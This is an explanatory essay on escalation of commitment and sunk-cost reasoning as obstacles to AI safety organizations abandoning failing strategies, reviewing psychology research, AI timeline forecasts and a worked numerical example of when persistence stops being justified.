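# Escalation of Commitment and Organizational Identity as Obstacles to Abandoning AI Safety Strategies

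## What escalation of commitment is and how it applies to AI safety strategies

Escalation of commitment, commonly called throwing good money after bad, means continuing to invest in a course of action after bad results, beyond what its prospects justify. Research on it began in the 1970s with an experiment by the organizational psychologist Barry Staw. Psychologists and management scholars have since studied it in bank lending, professional basketball, and large building projects such as the Sydney Opera House.

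Organizations that work on AI safety are also vulnerable to escalation of commitment. Most have limited money and staff, and many have committed both to one idea about how to make advanced AI safe. Nobody yet knows which ideas will work, and some will probably fail. People who built their careers and institutions on a failing idea will then have to notice that it is failing, admit it and stop. Delay at any of these steps leaves less time to develop a better one.

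### The three conditions

*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment and Regret Aversion* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for an escalation situation. First, someone has put money, time or effort into a course of action they chose to reach a goal. Second, feedback suggests that the action is not achieving the goal. Third, the person can still either withdraw or invest more, often in the hope of recovering their losses.

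Those conditions alone would cover every case of persistence after bad news, which is too broad. Kelly and Milkman, in the encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, reserve the term for cases where someone continues even though objective evidence indicates that continuing is unwise. A manager who must either retrain a weak employee or replace her meets all three conditions, yet retraining may well be the right call. Escalation is persisting too long with a futile course, and the psychology paper *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* contrasts it with the opposite mistake of abandoning a good course too early.

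Researchers differ on how much the decision-maker has to know for a decision to count as escalation. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* defines escalation as investing in an endeavor "that one knows is failing". This definition fits organizations poorly, because the bad news may never reach the person who decides, or may reach her in a form she can explain away. Kelly and Milkman's definition depends on what the evidence indicates, so it covers those cases too.

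The opposite of escalation is de-escalation: reducing or ending investment in a failing course of action.

### Sunk costs are one cause among several

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The sunk cost effect is the tendency to let that past spending influence a present choice. Suppose an organization has spent $8 million on a research program. Spending another $2 million on it would give a 10 percent chance of a useful result, while spending the same $2 million on a rival program would give a 20 percent chance of an equally useful one. If V is the value of the result in millions of dollars, continuing is worth 0.1V − 2 − 8 and switching is worth 0.2V − 2 − 8. The 8 appears in both expressions, so it doesn't affect which is larger. A director who continues "because we have already put eight million into this" is showing the sunk cost effect.

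A different director might continue because she would lose her job if the program closed. She too escalates, but for a private benefit rather than because of the $8 million. A private benefit is something decision-makers gain from a project's survival apart from its value to the mission. *The Reciprocal Relationships* lists further causes, including overconfidence, the reputational damage of admitting failure, political barriers inside the organization, and the need to justify oneself. An observer therefore cannot diagnose a sunk cost effect from behavior alone and has to find out why the person continued.

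Some pressures discourage escalation. People dislike looking wasteful, and a publicly announced limit is awkward to ignore. The second pressure is the idea behind stopping rules, which are conditions written down in advance under which a project ends or must be justified again.

Two more causes come from belonging to a group. Organizational identity is what members regard as central, lasting and distinctive about their organization. If members of an institute think of it as the place that does one kind of research, a proposal to drop that research sounds to them like a proposal to abandon the institute itself. Identity-protective reasoning is judging evidence by whether it supports the beliefs that mark membership of one's group. A person can do this sincerely, asking for stronger proof of unwelcome findings than of welcome ones without noticing.

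There is some reason to expect both escalation of commitment and attachment to organizational identity in AI safety. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff on the donors and nonprofits concerned with catastrophic AI risk, describes a field that grew up together with one distinctive culture. That culture came from transhumanism, the "rationalist" community around the blog LessWrong, and effective altruism, a movement for evidence-based giving. Critics have called the result a near-monoculture. But the culture also prizes openness to inconvenient truths, which should help its members drop a failing idea. The chapter does not measure which tendency is stronger in practice.

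### What an AI safety strategy is

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent and reduce harms from AI systems through technical controls, organizational processes and governance standards. "Alignment" is the narrower technical problem of keeping the objectives and behavior of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values, even under the worst conditions. An agenda is a research or policy program built on one idea of how to make advanced AI safe. A strategy is an organization's plan for reducing AI risk, and it may rest on one agenda or several. The fallback is the strategy the organization would turn to if it dropped its main one.

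Most strategies draw on four kinds of work:

- Alignment research looks for ways of training and designing AI systems so that they pursue what people intend.
- Interpretability research tries to read a model's internal workings, so that a dangerous aim could come to light even if the model's answers gave no sign of it.
- Conditional commitments are promises by AI companies to add safeguards or halt development if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability.
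- Policy advocacy seeks laws, regulations or treaties, with aims that run from compulsory testing to a pause in development.

Each AI safety strategy can fail in its own way. A training method that works on today's models may break on stronger ones. Interpretability researchers may learn to understand small parts of a model without ever being able to establish that the whole model is safe. Companies may weaken their safety promises once a competitor pulls ahead, and legislators may not act.

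Such a failure is hard to recognize because the second condition, negative feedback, is seldom clear. Campos and Schiff explain that extinction is unique and irreversible, so nobody can learn from past instances, and that if no catastrophe occurs, it is hard to tell which efforts deserve credit. Environmental groups can measure water quality or carbon emissions, but AI safety funders rely on indirect indicators, which they choose according to their views about which paths are dangerous. One camp expects language models to become good enough to automate safety research, so it sees a jump in a model's abilities as progress. Another camp wants a pause because it thinks this automation will not succeed and may backfire, so it sees the same jump as a warning.

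Outside checks could supply some of the missing feedback, but they appear to be rare. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external adversarial test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations at some length. The study was small and had only one coder, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8 percent.

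### What abandoning a strategy looks like

An organization can abandon a strategy by closing the program, shrinking it, or moving its staff to other work. Closure is the easiest to see. Campos and Schiff mention Lightcone Infrastructure, which shut a core program over doubts about whether it had done good or harm. Shrinking can take the form of a hiring freeze and a smaller budget while the program stays on the website. When staff move to other work, the organization may keep its name, its funders and most of its people, and outsiders may learn of the change only from what the staff publish next. Counting closures will therefore miss much of the de-escalation. Conversely, a team can rename its agenda and carry on as before.

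People disagree about how easy it is to stop a research program. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used the idea of option value to argue that research of uncertain worth should continue, since stopping a program is much easier than starting one. A commenter replied that the opposite is often true, because people who are paid to do something can find it very hard to stop, especially if impartial outsiders cannot judge the work. Neither the post nor the comment supported its claim with data.

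A project's funder and its leader may also reasonably disagree about whether to close it. In *Reconsidering the Celebration of Project Cancellations*, a forum discussion of charities, one participant noted that a funder can move money from a failed project to a better one, but that less is gained by freeing the staff, who might have found equally useful jobs anyway. A leader who still believes in the project may sensibly prefer to change its plan or look for new funders.

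### Why late recognition costs more here

A fallback strategy takes time because someone has to recruit researchers, secure access to models and computing power, win over funders or legislators, and then do the work. Training alone takes six months in SERI MATS, a program described by Campos and Schiff that teaches newcomers the skills of AI safety research.

Some forecasters think little time is left. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, 2026, gives new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a group known for its "AI 2027" scenario. All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss its human ones than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The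 forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave the superhuman researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. They changed their forecasts mostly because METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with most of the speedup due to AI itself.

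Other forecasts put artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AI forecasts, compares the AI Futures Project with LEAP, a panel of experts and "superforecasters" (people with the best records at predicting world events). LEAP's median date for AGI was 2050. Its definition is demanding, requiring AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before the news that led the AI Futures group to change its forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had underestimated progress, and that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most.

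How much a delay matters depends on which of these dates is right. Let T be the months until the milestone, s the months a fallback needs to get going, and d the months an organization loses before it admits that its main strategy has failed. The fallback then has T − s − d months to do its work. Suppose s is six and d is three. At the start of December 2026, the end of 2027 is 13 months away, so the delay cuts the fallback's working time from seven months to four, a loss of more than 40 percent. A seven-month delay would leave it no time at all. If the milestone comes in 2050, the three-month delay takes away only about 1 percent of the working time. This calculation is crude, since useful work need not end at the milestone, but it shows why a slowness to admit failure that does little harm to a university department might ruin an AI safety organization.

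T can also change. The AI Futures forecast holds only without a deliberate slowdown, and some policy advocates are working for one. If they succeeded, there would be more time to try each of the other strategies and to recover if it failed.

### What kind of evidence exists

No published study appears to measure escalation of commitment inside AI safety organizations. The nearest work tests an AI model, so it is not evidence about the staff of those organizations. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials of investment tasks adapted from Staw's experiment on o4-mini, an OpenAI language model. Acting alone, the model cut funding for a failing division, and cut it slightly more when it had made the original choice itself, the reverse of the human pattern Staw reported. When two instances of the model deliberated as equals, they escalated in 99.2 percent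 of trials, compared with 46.2 percent when one decided and the other advised. In another test, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, and it gave that division 69 percent of the money on average. The prompt for that role also included stock options, a divorce and a child's tuition fees, so the result cannot be attributed to identity alone.

Most of what is known about escalation in people comes from settings other than AI safety. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that most of them use hypothetical scenarios in which nobody loses real money or a job. Field studies have real stakes. Kelly and Milkman cite research on bank executives who held on to problem loans, stock analysts whose forecasts became more extreme after earlier ones proved wrong, and basketball teams that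 gave their top draft picks more playing time than performance warranted. Case studies follow a single organization for longer. A University of Delaware article on a review of the research mentions a hospital in England that continued unsafe practices for more than a decade.

Nobody has tested whether these findings apply to AI safety. Researchers can say with some confidence that a bank held on to a loan too long, or a team to a basketball player, because loans have repayment records and players have statistics. Safety agendas have no comparable measure. The factors identified in the experiments, such as responsibility for the first decision and fear for one's reputation, surely exist in safety organizations too, but how strong they are there is unknown. The direct evidence is a small number of documented changes of course, which would not include an organization that persisted too long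 without ever admitting it.

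## When it is reasonable to persist despite bad results

Many research programs that eventually succeed have bad years, so a run of poor results doesn't prove that an organization should stop. Persisting is reasonable as long as continuing the main agenda, with the option to switch later, gives the mission at least as good a chance as switching to the fallback now. If continuing gives it a worse chance and the organization continues anyway, it is escalating its commitment.

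The comparison has to use what the decision-makers knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they chose. In *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Ryan Doody points out that someone can choose rationally at every step and still, through bad luck, end up worse off than if they had chosen differently. Likewise, an organization can be right to close an agenda that would have worked, or can escalate its commitment and succeed by luck.

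Researchers and philosophers have defended persistence on several grounds. Weak evidence of failure and the value of learning more fit the standard above, since they affect the chance of success. Reputation and respect for past effort are harder to reconcile with it, especially when an organization exists to reduce a risk to everyone.

### Bad results may be weak evidence

Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, questioned whether the behavior that researchers call escalation involves any mistake. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues develop the argument, holding that information can show a project to be failing only if the decision-maker had a credible criterion beforehand. Without one, an observer who speaks of a "decision error" is applying their own criterion. They also complain that the escalation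 literature describes projects as both "failing" and "uncertain" without explaining how a project can be both. They built a computer model in which a manager keeps revising estimates of a project's total costs and benefits as results come in. The simulated manager keeps investing in a way that most observers would call escalation, yet makes no error at any step.

Radzicki and colleagues' main case is Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver that Staw and Jerry Ross had presented as a prototype of escalation. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and its estimated operating loss eventually passed $300 million. But William Bennett, the premier of British Columbia, told the researchers that the fair was originally meant to attract international attention, tourists and Pacific trade, and to leave the province with better infrastructure. An operating loss would not show that the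 fair had failed to meet any of those goals.

This is a reasonable objection to critics who looked only at the operating loss. But Bennett, who gave the account of the fair's aims, had staked his career on the fair, and a cost nearly twenty times the estimate is bad news whatever the aims were. People can also revise their aims to suit their results. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) reports the philosopher Gilbert Harman's observation that we often adopt new ends, chosen so that our past efforts can count as means to them. Suppose an interpretability team sets out to verify that models are safe, and some years later describes its goal as improving general understanding of models. The team may have learned that the new goal is more valuable, or it may have picked a goal that it could not fail to reach.

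Some experimental evidence supports Bowen's view that unclear feedback drives persistence. Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) had people repeatedly allocate money to the marketing of a software product. Some received clear feedback at first and others ambiguous feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Only those whose early feedback had been ambiguous escalated their spending. This doesn't show that their persistence was reasonable, because ambiguity also lets people interpret the news as they would like.

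Bowen's argument helps justify persistence by decision-makers who could not have set a criterion for failure, but it does little to justify persistence by those who could have set one and didn't. If a safety institute never says what failure would look like, outsiders will struggle to show that it is escalating, but the institute will be equally unable to show that its persistence is justified.

### What continuing can teach

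McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that people can rationally take past spending into account because it carries information and affects reputation, and because money and time are limited. Gwern's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, which defends much of what people call sunk cost thinking, quotes an earlier version of the paper. The point about information depends on the hazard rate, the chance that a project succeeds in the next period given that it hasn't succeeded yet. Unless that rate is exactly constant, the amount already spent is relevant to whether to spend more.

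Past failures can be a reason to continue or to stop. Suppose a team has ten candidate methods and knows that exactly one works. After six failures, the next method has a 1 in 4 chance of working, up from 1 in 10 at the start, so the failures favor continuing. Suppose instead that the team doesn't know whether its approach can work at all. It gives the approach a 30 percent chance of being workable, and a workable approach has a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough each year. The chance of a breakthrough is 6 percent in the first year, but after three years without one, it falls to 3.6 percent for the fourth. AI safety agendas look more like the second case, because nobody has established that any of them will work on highly capable systems.

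Continuing for another year also gives an organization more results to judge by and keeps open the option of leaving, so an agenda with uncertain prospects can be worth more than its average chance of success suggests. This is a good reason to stay if those results could change the decision, but not if the leaders would carry on whatever the results were.

McAfee and his co-authors also note that people with little time left are less able to recoup what they put into something new, and so may be right to stay with what they have. Many AI safety organizations could use this argument if powerful AI is close, since a fallback may no longer be worth starting. But if the fallback would have been the better choice two years earlier, persisting is justified only because the organization waited.

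Gwern also warns that someone who is overoptimistic about new projects and always picks the most promising option may never finish anything. An organization can guard against this by allowing for the fallback's start-up time and likely disappointments before comparing it with the main agenda. But Gwern's defence mostly concerns individuals. Gwern accepts that sunk costs are probably a real problem in large organizations, though perhaps one that nobody can fix, and gives the example of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, which politicians and officials kept going because it served their own interests.

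Another defence of persisting rests on the limits of memory. *Mnemonomics* (2011), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Jeffrey Ely, accepts that agents who could process unlimited information should ignore sunk costs. But someone who no longer remembers why she began a project can infer from the size of her investment that she had good reasons. An institute whose founders have left could easily be in this position. A written record of the original reasons would serve it better than this inference, because the current staff could check whether those reasons still hold.

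### Reputation and respect for past effort

A record of finishing projects helps assure funders and partners that an organization will deliver. Researchers may be reluctant to spend years on an agenda that their employer could drop after one bad result. The philosopher Robert Nozick, as summarized on Marginal Revolution, suggested that following through also benefits the person who does it, because people who know they will follow through are more careful about what they start.

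In *Sunk Costs*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2004) is not much impressed by the argument from reputation. He compares it with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, but a small change in circumstances can make this a terrible strategy, and circumstances in AI safety change often. An organization could also earn a reputation for dropping ideas promptly when the evidence turns against them, which should appeal to funders who cannot judge the research themselves.

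Other arguments appeal directly to the past. In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that a person may reasonably want earlier sacrifices not to have been in vain. If others worked on a valuable project and can no longer complete it, someone who finishes it "redeems" their efforts. For example, if a researcher dies with a promising proof half done, her colleagues may have a reason to complete it that strangers lack.

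Weatherson finds the idea interesting but wants an account of which past actions deserve this treatment. His counterexample is the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark on a $5 million salary long after it was clear he couldn't hit. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen proposes that a past investment is truly sunk if and only if nothing one can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value. Money spent on a concert ticket is sunk, because going to a concert you no longer want to see doesn't make the ticket a better purchase. Years of effort may not be sunk if there is still a chance to make them worthwhile.

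Under Kauppinen's test, whether continuing an agenda redeems past work depends on its chance of success, which the original comparison already includes. If an agenda has a 4 percent chance of working, continuing it has a 4 percent chance of redeeming the work already done and a 96 percent chance of adding more fruitless years. Closing it may redeem more if the staff publish what went wrong and other researchers avoid the same mistake.

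Doody's defence is the most sympathetic to people who honor sunk costs, but it supports the case against organizations that do. Someone might go to the opera because she paid $100 for the ticket, even if she no longer feels like going, yet nobody feels pressure to wear a rented raincoat on a sunny day. Doody explains that going to the opera lets her tell a believable story in which nothing went wrong, whereas wearing the raincoat would fool nobody. He thinks it is reasonable for people to care about such stories because they depend on others who want capable and predictable teammates. But he concedes that business textbooks are right to call honoring sunk costs irrational for anyone whose main aim is to make money.

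An AI safety organization's main aim is to reduce risk. Its director may reasonably want her career to look coherent, but if she continues an agenda for that reason, she benefits personally and harms the mission. Doody's argument therefore shows how a reasonable person can escalate, but it doesn't justify the escalation from the organization's point of view.

In the recent paper *Choices without preferences*, the psychologists Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue that people often have incomplete preferences, meaning they cannot rank some of their options, and that sticking with an earlier choice can then be a rational way to stay consistent. An institute that sees no way to compare interpretability with policy advocacy might reasonably keep doing whichever it already does. This reason to persist weakens as evidence comes in, because enough bad results can make the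 comparison clear.

IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) illustrates the idea with people who persisted and were right. John le Carré's first two novels sold modestly before the third became an international bestseller, and Tu Youyou searched some 2,000 traditional recipes to find a malaria drug. Such examples are poor evidence for persistence because they come only from cases that worked out, and they don't show how many novelists with two modest sellers went on to write a third.

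### A worked example

Invented numbers make the standard easier to apply. Suppose an institute has five years before its work stops mattering, and its agenda has a 30 percent chance of being workable. A workable agenda has an 80 percent chance of succeeding if the institute pursues it to the end, and an unworkable one cannot succeed. The agenda therefore starts with a 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percent chance of success. The fallback's chance of success is 3 percentage points for each year left when the institute switches, so switching at once would give 15 percent.

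The agenda has a milestone each year. A workable agenda meets it with probability 0.6, and an unworkable one meets it by luck with probability 0.2. A miss therefore has probability 0.4 if the agenda is workable and 0.8 if it is not, so each miss halves the odds that the agenda is workable.

After one miss, the odds fall from 0.3/0.7, or 0.429, to 0.214, which is a probability of 17.6 percent. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 14.1 percent chance of success. With four years left, the fallback is worth 12 percent, so the institute should continue.

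After two missed milestones, staying with the agenda to the end is worth 7.7 percent and switching to the fallback is worth 9 percent, so promising to stay to the end would be a mistake. But the institute can stay for one more year and then decide. It has a 23.9 percent chance of meeting the third milestone, which would raise the agenda's value to 19.5 percent. If it misses, it switches with two years left, for 6 percent. Staying one more year is therefore worth 0.239 × 19.5 + 0.761 × 6, or 9.2 percent, slightly more than switching now.

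After three missed milestones, switching is worth 6 percent. Staying another year is worth 4.8 percent, because it gives a 22 percent chance of meeting the fourth milestone, after which the agenda would be worth 11.1 percent, and a 78 percent chance of falling back on the remaining 3 percent. Since switching is now worth more, escalation begins here if the institute stays.

This calculation leaves out the money already spent but includes the missed milestones, because they are evidence about the agenda. After three misses, the considerations of reputation and past effort would have to be worth more to the mission than 1.2 percentage points of success to justify one more year.

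If the institute words the milestone more vaguely, so that an unworkable agenda meets it with probability 0.35, a miss is weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds that the agenda is workable by 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62, instead of halving them. After three misses the agenda is still worth 7.3 percent, against 6 percent for the fallback, so the institute is right to continue.

| Misses in a row | Years left | Switch now | Clear milestone: stay to the end | Clear milestone: stay one year, then choose | Vague milestone: stay to the end |
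|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15% | 24% | 24.7% | 24% |
| 1 | 4 | 12% | 14.1% | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 3 | 9% | 7.7% | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| 3 | 2 | 6% | 4.1% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 3% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 4.6% |

With the vague milestone, the agenda beats the fallback in every row, so even an unbiased director who missed every milestone would never reach a point where switching was better. Teaching her to ignore sunk costs would change nothing, because she already ignores them, but a clearer milestone would let her leave after the third miss. Outsiders could not tell her from a director who was escalating. If she chose the vague wording because she wanted the agenda to survive, bias had already influenced her decisions before the first result came in.

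The starting estimate matters as much as the milestone. A director who gave the agenda a 50 percent chance of being workable would still put that chance at 8.9 percent after three clear misses, and would also continue to the end. An agenda's founders are likely to start with high estimates, so they can reason as carefully as a skeptic and reach a different answer.

### Quitting too early

An organization can also give up too early. Doody cites experiments by the psychologist Chip Heath on the reverse sunk cost effect, in which people abandon a project because its total cost has come to exceed its value, even though they would lose less by finishing it. For example, someone might buy an old house to renovate, see the market fall, and sell it unrenovated. If the house had been a gift, she would have finished the work and then sold it.

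An overly strict stopping rule has a similar effect. In the worked example, a workable agenda misses its first clear milestone 40 percent of the time. If the institute closes the agenda when it misses the first milestone, and otherwise continues to the end, its chance of success is 22.6 percent. Closing it only after three misses in a row raises that to 24.7 percent. Never stopping gives 24 percent, so with these numbers, never stopping is better than stopping at the first miss.

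## Sunk costs and the need to justify past decisions

The director in the worked example left past spending out of her calculations. Real people often don't, and some openly argue that nobody should. In 1981, as the US Congress reviewed the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, Senator Denton argued that ending a project after $1.1 billion of investment would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer (1985) quote him in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* to illustrate the sunk cost effect. They acknowledge that he may have had other motives, but he evidently expected this argument to persuade.

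The meta-analysis *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) sorts the causes of escalation into four types: project features, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressure, and organizational structure. Money already spent and the wish to justify a past choice are both psychological causes, and either can lead one person to overinvest without pressure from colleagues.

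### Defending one's own choice

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw tested how the wish to justify a past choice affects later investment. He asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, and the other half read that someone else had chosen. In each half, some students then learned that the funded division had done well over the next five years, and others that it had done badly. Everyone then divided another $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw recorded how much went to the one funded earlier.

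| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.2 million | about $13 million |
| Someone else | $8.4 million | $9.4 million |

After bad results, students who had chosen the division themselves gave it over $3 million more than students who had inherited it. Staw attributed the gap to self-justification. For students who had chosen the division, cutting its funding would have meant admitting that their original choice was a mistake, while giving it more money let them keep hoping to be proved right. Psychologists often connect this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, such as "I make good decisions" and "my decision failed".

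Students gave a successful division less than half the money, and those who had inherited the earlier choice gave more to a failing division than to a successful one. Some of them probably thought, reasonably, that a struggling division needed research money more. So the only good evidence of self-justification is the difference, after bad news, between students who had made the earlier choice and those who had inherited it.

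Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, found no escalation in the condition where Staw had seen the most. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found that they put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists that attempt as failed and another, by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), as mixed. A preregistered replication by Dhanda and colleagues found partial support. Self-justification may still be common, but Staw's experiment can't establish how common.

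### Avoiding waste

Arkes and Blumer proposed a different motive, the wish not to appear wasteful. In their best-known study, students imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, another firm began selling a plane that was also invisible to radar, faster and more economical. Of 48 students, 41 (85 percent) said they would spend the last tenth of the research money. A second group considered the same project as a new $1 million proposal, with the rival plane already on the market, and only 10 of 60 (17 percent) said they would go ahead. Because the second group might have assumed that a $1 million plane would be shoddy, Arkes and Blumer asked another group about a new $10 million proposal. Again, 10 of 60 said yes.

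They then described the company in the third person, so that the students were judging somebody else's decision. Of these students, 37 of 58 (64 percent) favored finishing the plane, compared with 2 of 37 (5 percent) who favored starting it. The gap shrank from 69 percentage points to 58. Personal responsibility may have added to the effect, but most of it remained when people had no choice of their own to defend. Handing a project to a new decision-maker might therefore remove the need to justify a past decision without removing the influence of sunk costs.

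In another study, students imagined owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a much better press for $10,000. When the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students (77 percent) said they would buy the competitor's press. When it had gone on a new press, only 43 of 81 (53 percent) said they would, though the improvement over the press they had was proportionally the same. A safety institute that has just built its own tools for one interpretability method could turn down a better method because of what it has already spent.

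Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. In one experiment, students imagined they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for a more enjoyable one to Wisconsin, both on the same weekend, and 33 of 61 chose Michigan. When other students imagined winning a free choice between the two trips, 44 of 86 also chose Michigan. These students had no sunk cost, so some may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

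In the theater study, which used real money, Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay full price or one of two discounted prices. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with about 3.3 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The final sample had only 54 people, so this is suggestive at best, but the fading effect fits the idea that people gradually stop thinking about a payment.

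*Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of later work by Arkes on the same motive, supports that motive, although it reproduced the results of only two of the three studies it repeated. In one of the two, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

Past spending can also distort a person's forecast. Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the radar-invisible plane's chance of financial success. Those told of the earlier spending estimated 41 percent on average, while those considering a fresh proposal estimated 34 percent. The researchers couldn't tell whether this optimism led people to continue or helped them excuse a decision they had already made.

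A distortion of that size would change the director's decision in the worked example. After three clear misses, the agenda had about a 5 percent chance of being workable, so switching was the better choice. If she overestimated that chance by seven points, staying to the end would seem to offer a 9.7 percent chance of success, compared with 6 percent for the fallback. She would continue, sincerely believing that the money already spent had not influenced her. This is only an illustration, because the seven points come from a story about airplanes.

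### Why a loss makes a gamble attractive

Prospect theory, published by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in 1979, describes how people choose under risk. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, and each additional dollar of loss hurts less than the one before.

A simplified version shows how this can produce escalation. Suppose a gain of x million dollars has a felt value of √x, and a loss of x million has one of −2√x. Someone can spend $2 million for a 15 percent chance of getting $10 million back, which loses half a million dollars on average.

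- With no earlier losses, she has a 15 percent chance of gaining $8 million, which feels like +2.83, and an 85 percent chance of losing $2 million, which feels like −2.83. The average is −1.98, worse than the zero she gets by declining, so she declines.
- If she has already lost $8 million on the project and still counts it, stopping feels like −5.66. Spending the $2 million gives a 15 percent chance of breaking even, which feels like zero, and an 85 percent chance of a $10 million loss, which feels like −6.32. The average is −5.38, so she continues.

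The bet is equally bad in both cases, but losing another $2 million would now lower her felt value by only 0.67, while recovering everything would raise it by 5.66. Arkes and Blumer add that people give extra weight to certain losses. Stopping makes the loss certain, so any long shot looks better by comparison. They cite a 1956 study of racetrack betting that found long shots were most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors were behind.

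Unlike self-justification, this account doesn't require the decision-maker to have chosen the project. A new director who inherits the $8 million loss and treats it as her own to recover would make the same gamble, while one who writes it off on her first day would judge the gamble from a starting point of zero and decline it.

Feldman and Wong (2018), in *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, offer another explanation for some of the laboratory results. Bad news makes people feel they should act, and in the usual scenarios, acting means investing more. They rewrote the radar scenario in two versions. In one, the project would end unless the manager approved the next budget, and in the other, it would continue unless she ordered a stop. Students in Hong Kong rated their willingness to continue at 57 out of 100 when continuing required action and at 40 when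 stopping required action.

The average effect across four experiments was moderate (0.37 standard deviations). In the second experiment, the gap was half as large and could have been due to chance. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, a funder who requires a fresh decision every year may find that managers with bad results feel more inclined to renew.

### The pull of a nearly finished project

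In *Throwing Good Money After Bad* (1990), Howard Garland varied the share of a project's budget that people had already spent. Their willingness to spend more rose linearly with that share.

Garland's result is hard to interpret because the share of the budget spent usually rises with the share of the project completed. Finishing can be the right choice even for a project that nobody should have started. A bridge that costs $10 million and is worth $6 million is a bad investment, but once the builders have spent $5 million and half the bridge stands, another $5 million buys something worth $6 million. It is legitimate to base the decision to finish on the remaining cost. When Garland and Donald Conlon later separated money spent from closeness to completion, closeness to completion had the stronger influence.

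Arkes and Blumer's airline story partly avoids this problem, since the remaining cost was $1 million whether the project was nearly done or just starting, and the rival's plane was better in both cases. Still, people may simply dislike leaving a project unfinished.

The share of a research budget already spent is a poor guide to how much of the work is done. An institute that has spent 80 percent of a five-year interpretability grant may be no closer to verifying that a model is safe than when it started. A director who feels "almost there" should be able to name the remaining work and estimate its cost.

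### How strong and how reliable the effect is

The best available estimate of the sunk cost effect comes from a meta-analysis of studies from 1976 to 2013. Across about 100 effect sizes, the average difference between people with high sunk costs and people with low or no sunk costs was 0.50 standard deviations.

They also separated two kinds of decision. A utilization decision is whether to use something already paid for, such as a theater ticket. A progress decision, the kind a research director faces, is whether to put more into an unfinished project. The average effect was 0.58 for utilization decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

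An effect of 0.44 means that the average person with a large sunk cost is about as inclined to continue as someone at the 67th percentile of those without one. This is a moderate tendency. The famous radar result is far larger, at about 1.9 on the same scale, so a reader who knew only that study would badly overestimate the effect.

The studies' results also varied much more than chance would explain. For progress decisions, the effect was larger when a long time had passed between the first investment and the next decision. The researchers could not separate the influence of time from that of money, since longer projects usually cost more. For utilization decisions, the effect shrank with time, as it had in Arkes and Blumer's theater study.

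Several careful studies found no sunk-cost effect or a small one. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010), in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?*, sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices and found that those that paid more did not use more. The meta-analysis suggests this was because the solution could be stored for later and nothing reminded families of the price.

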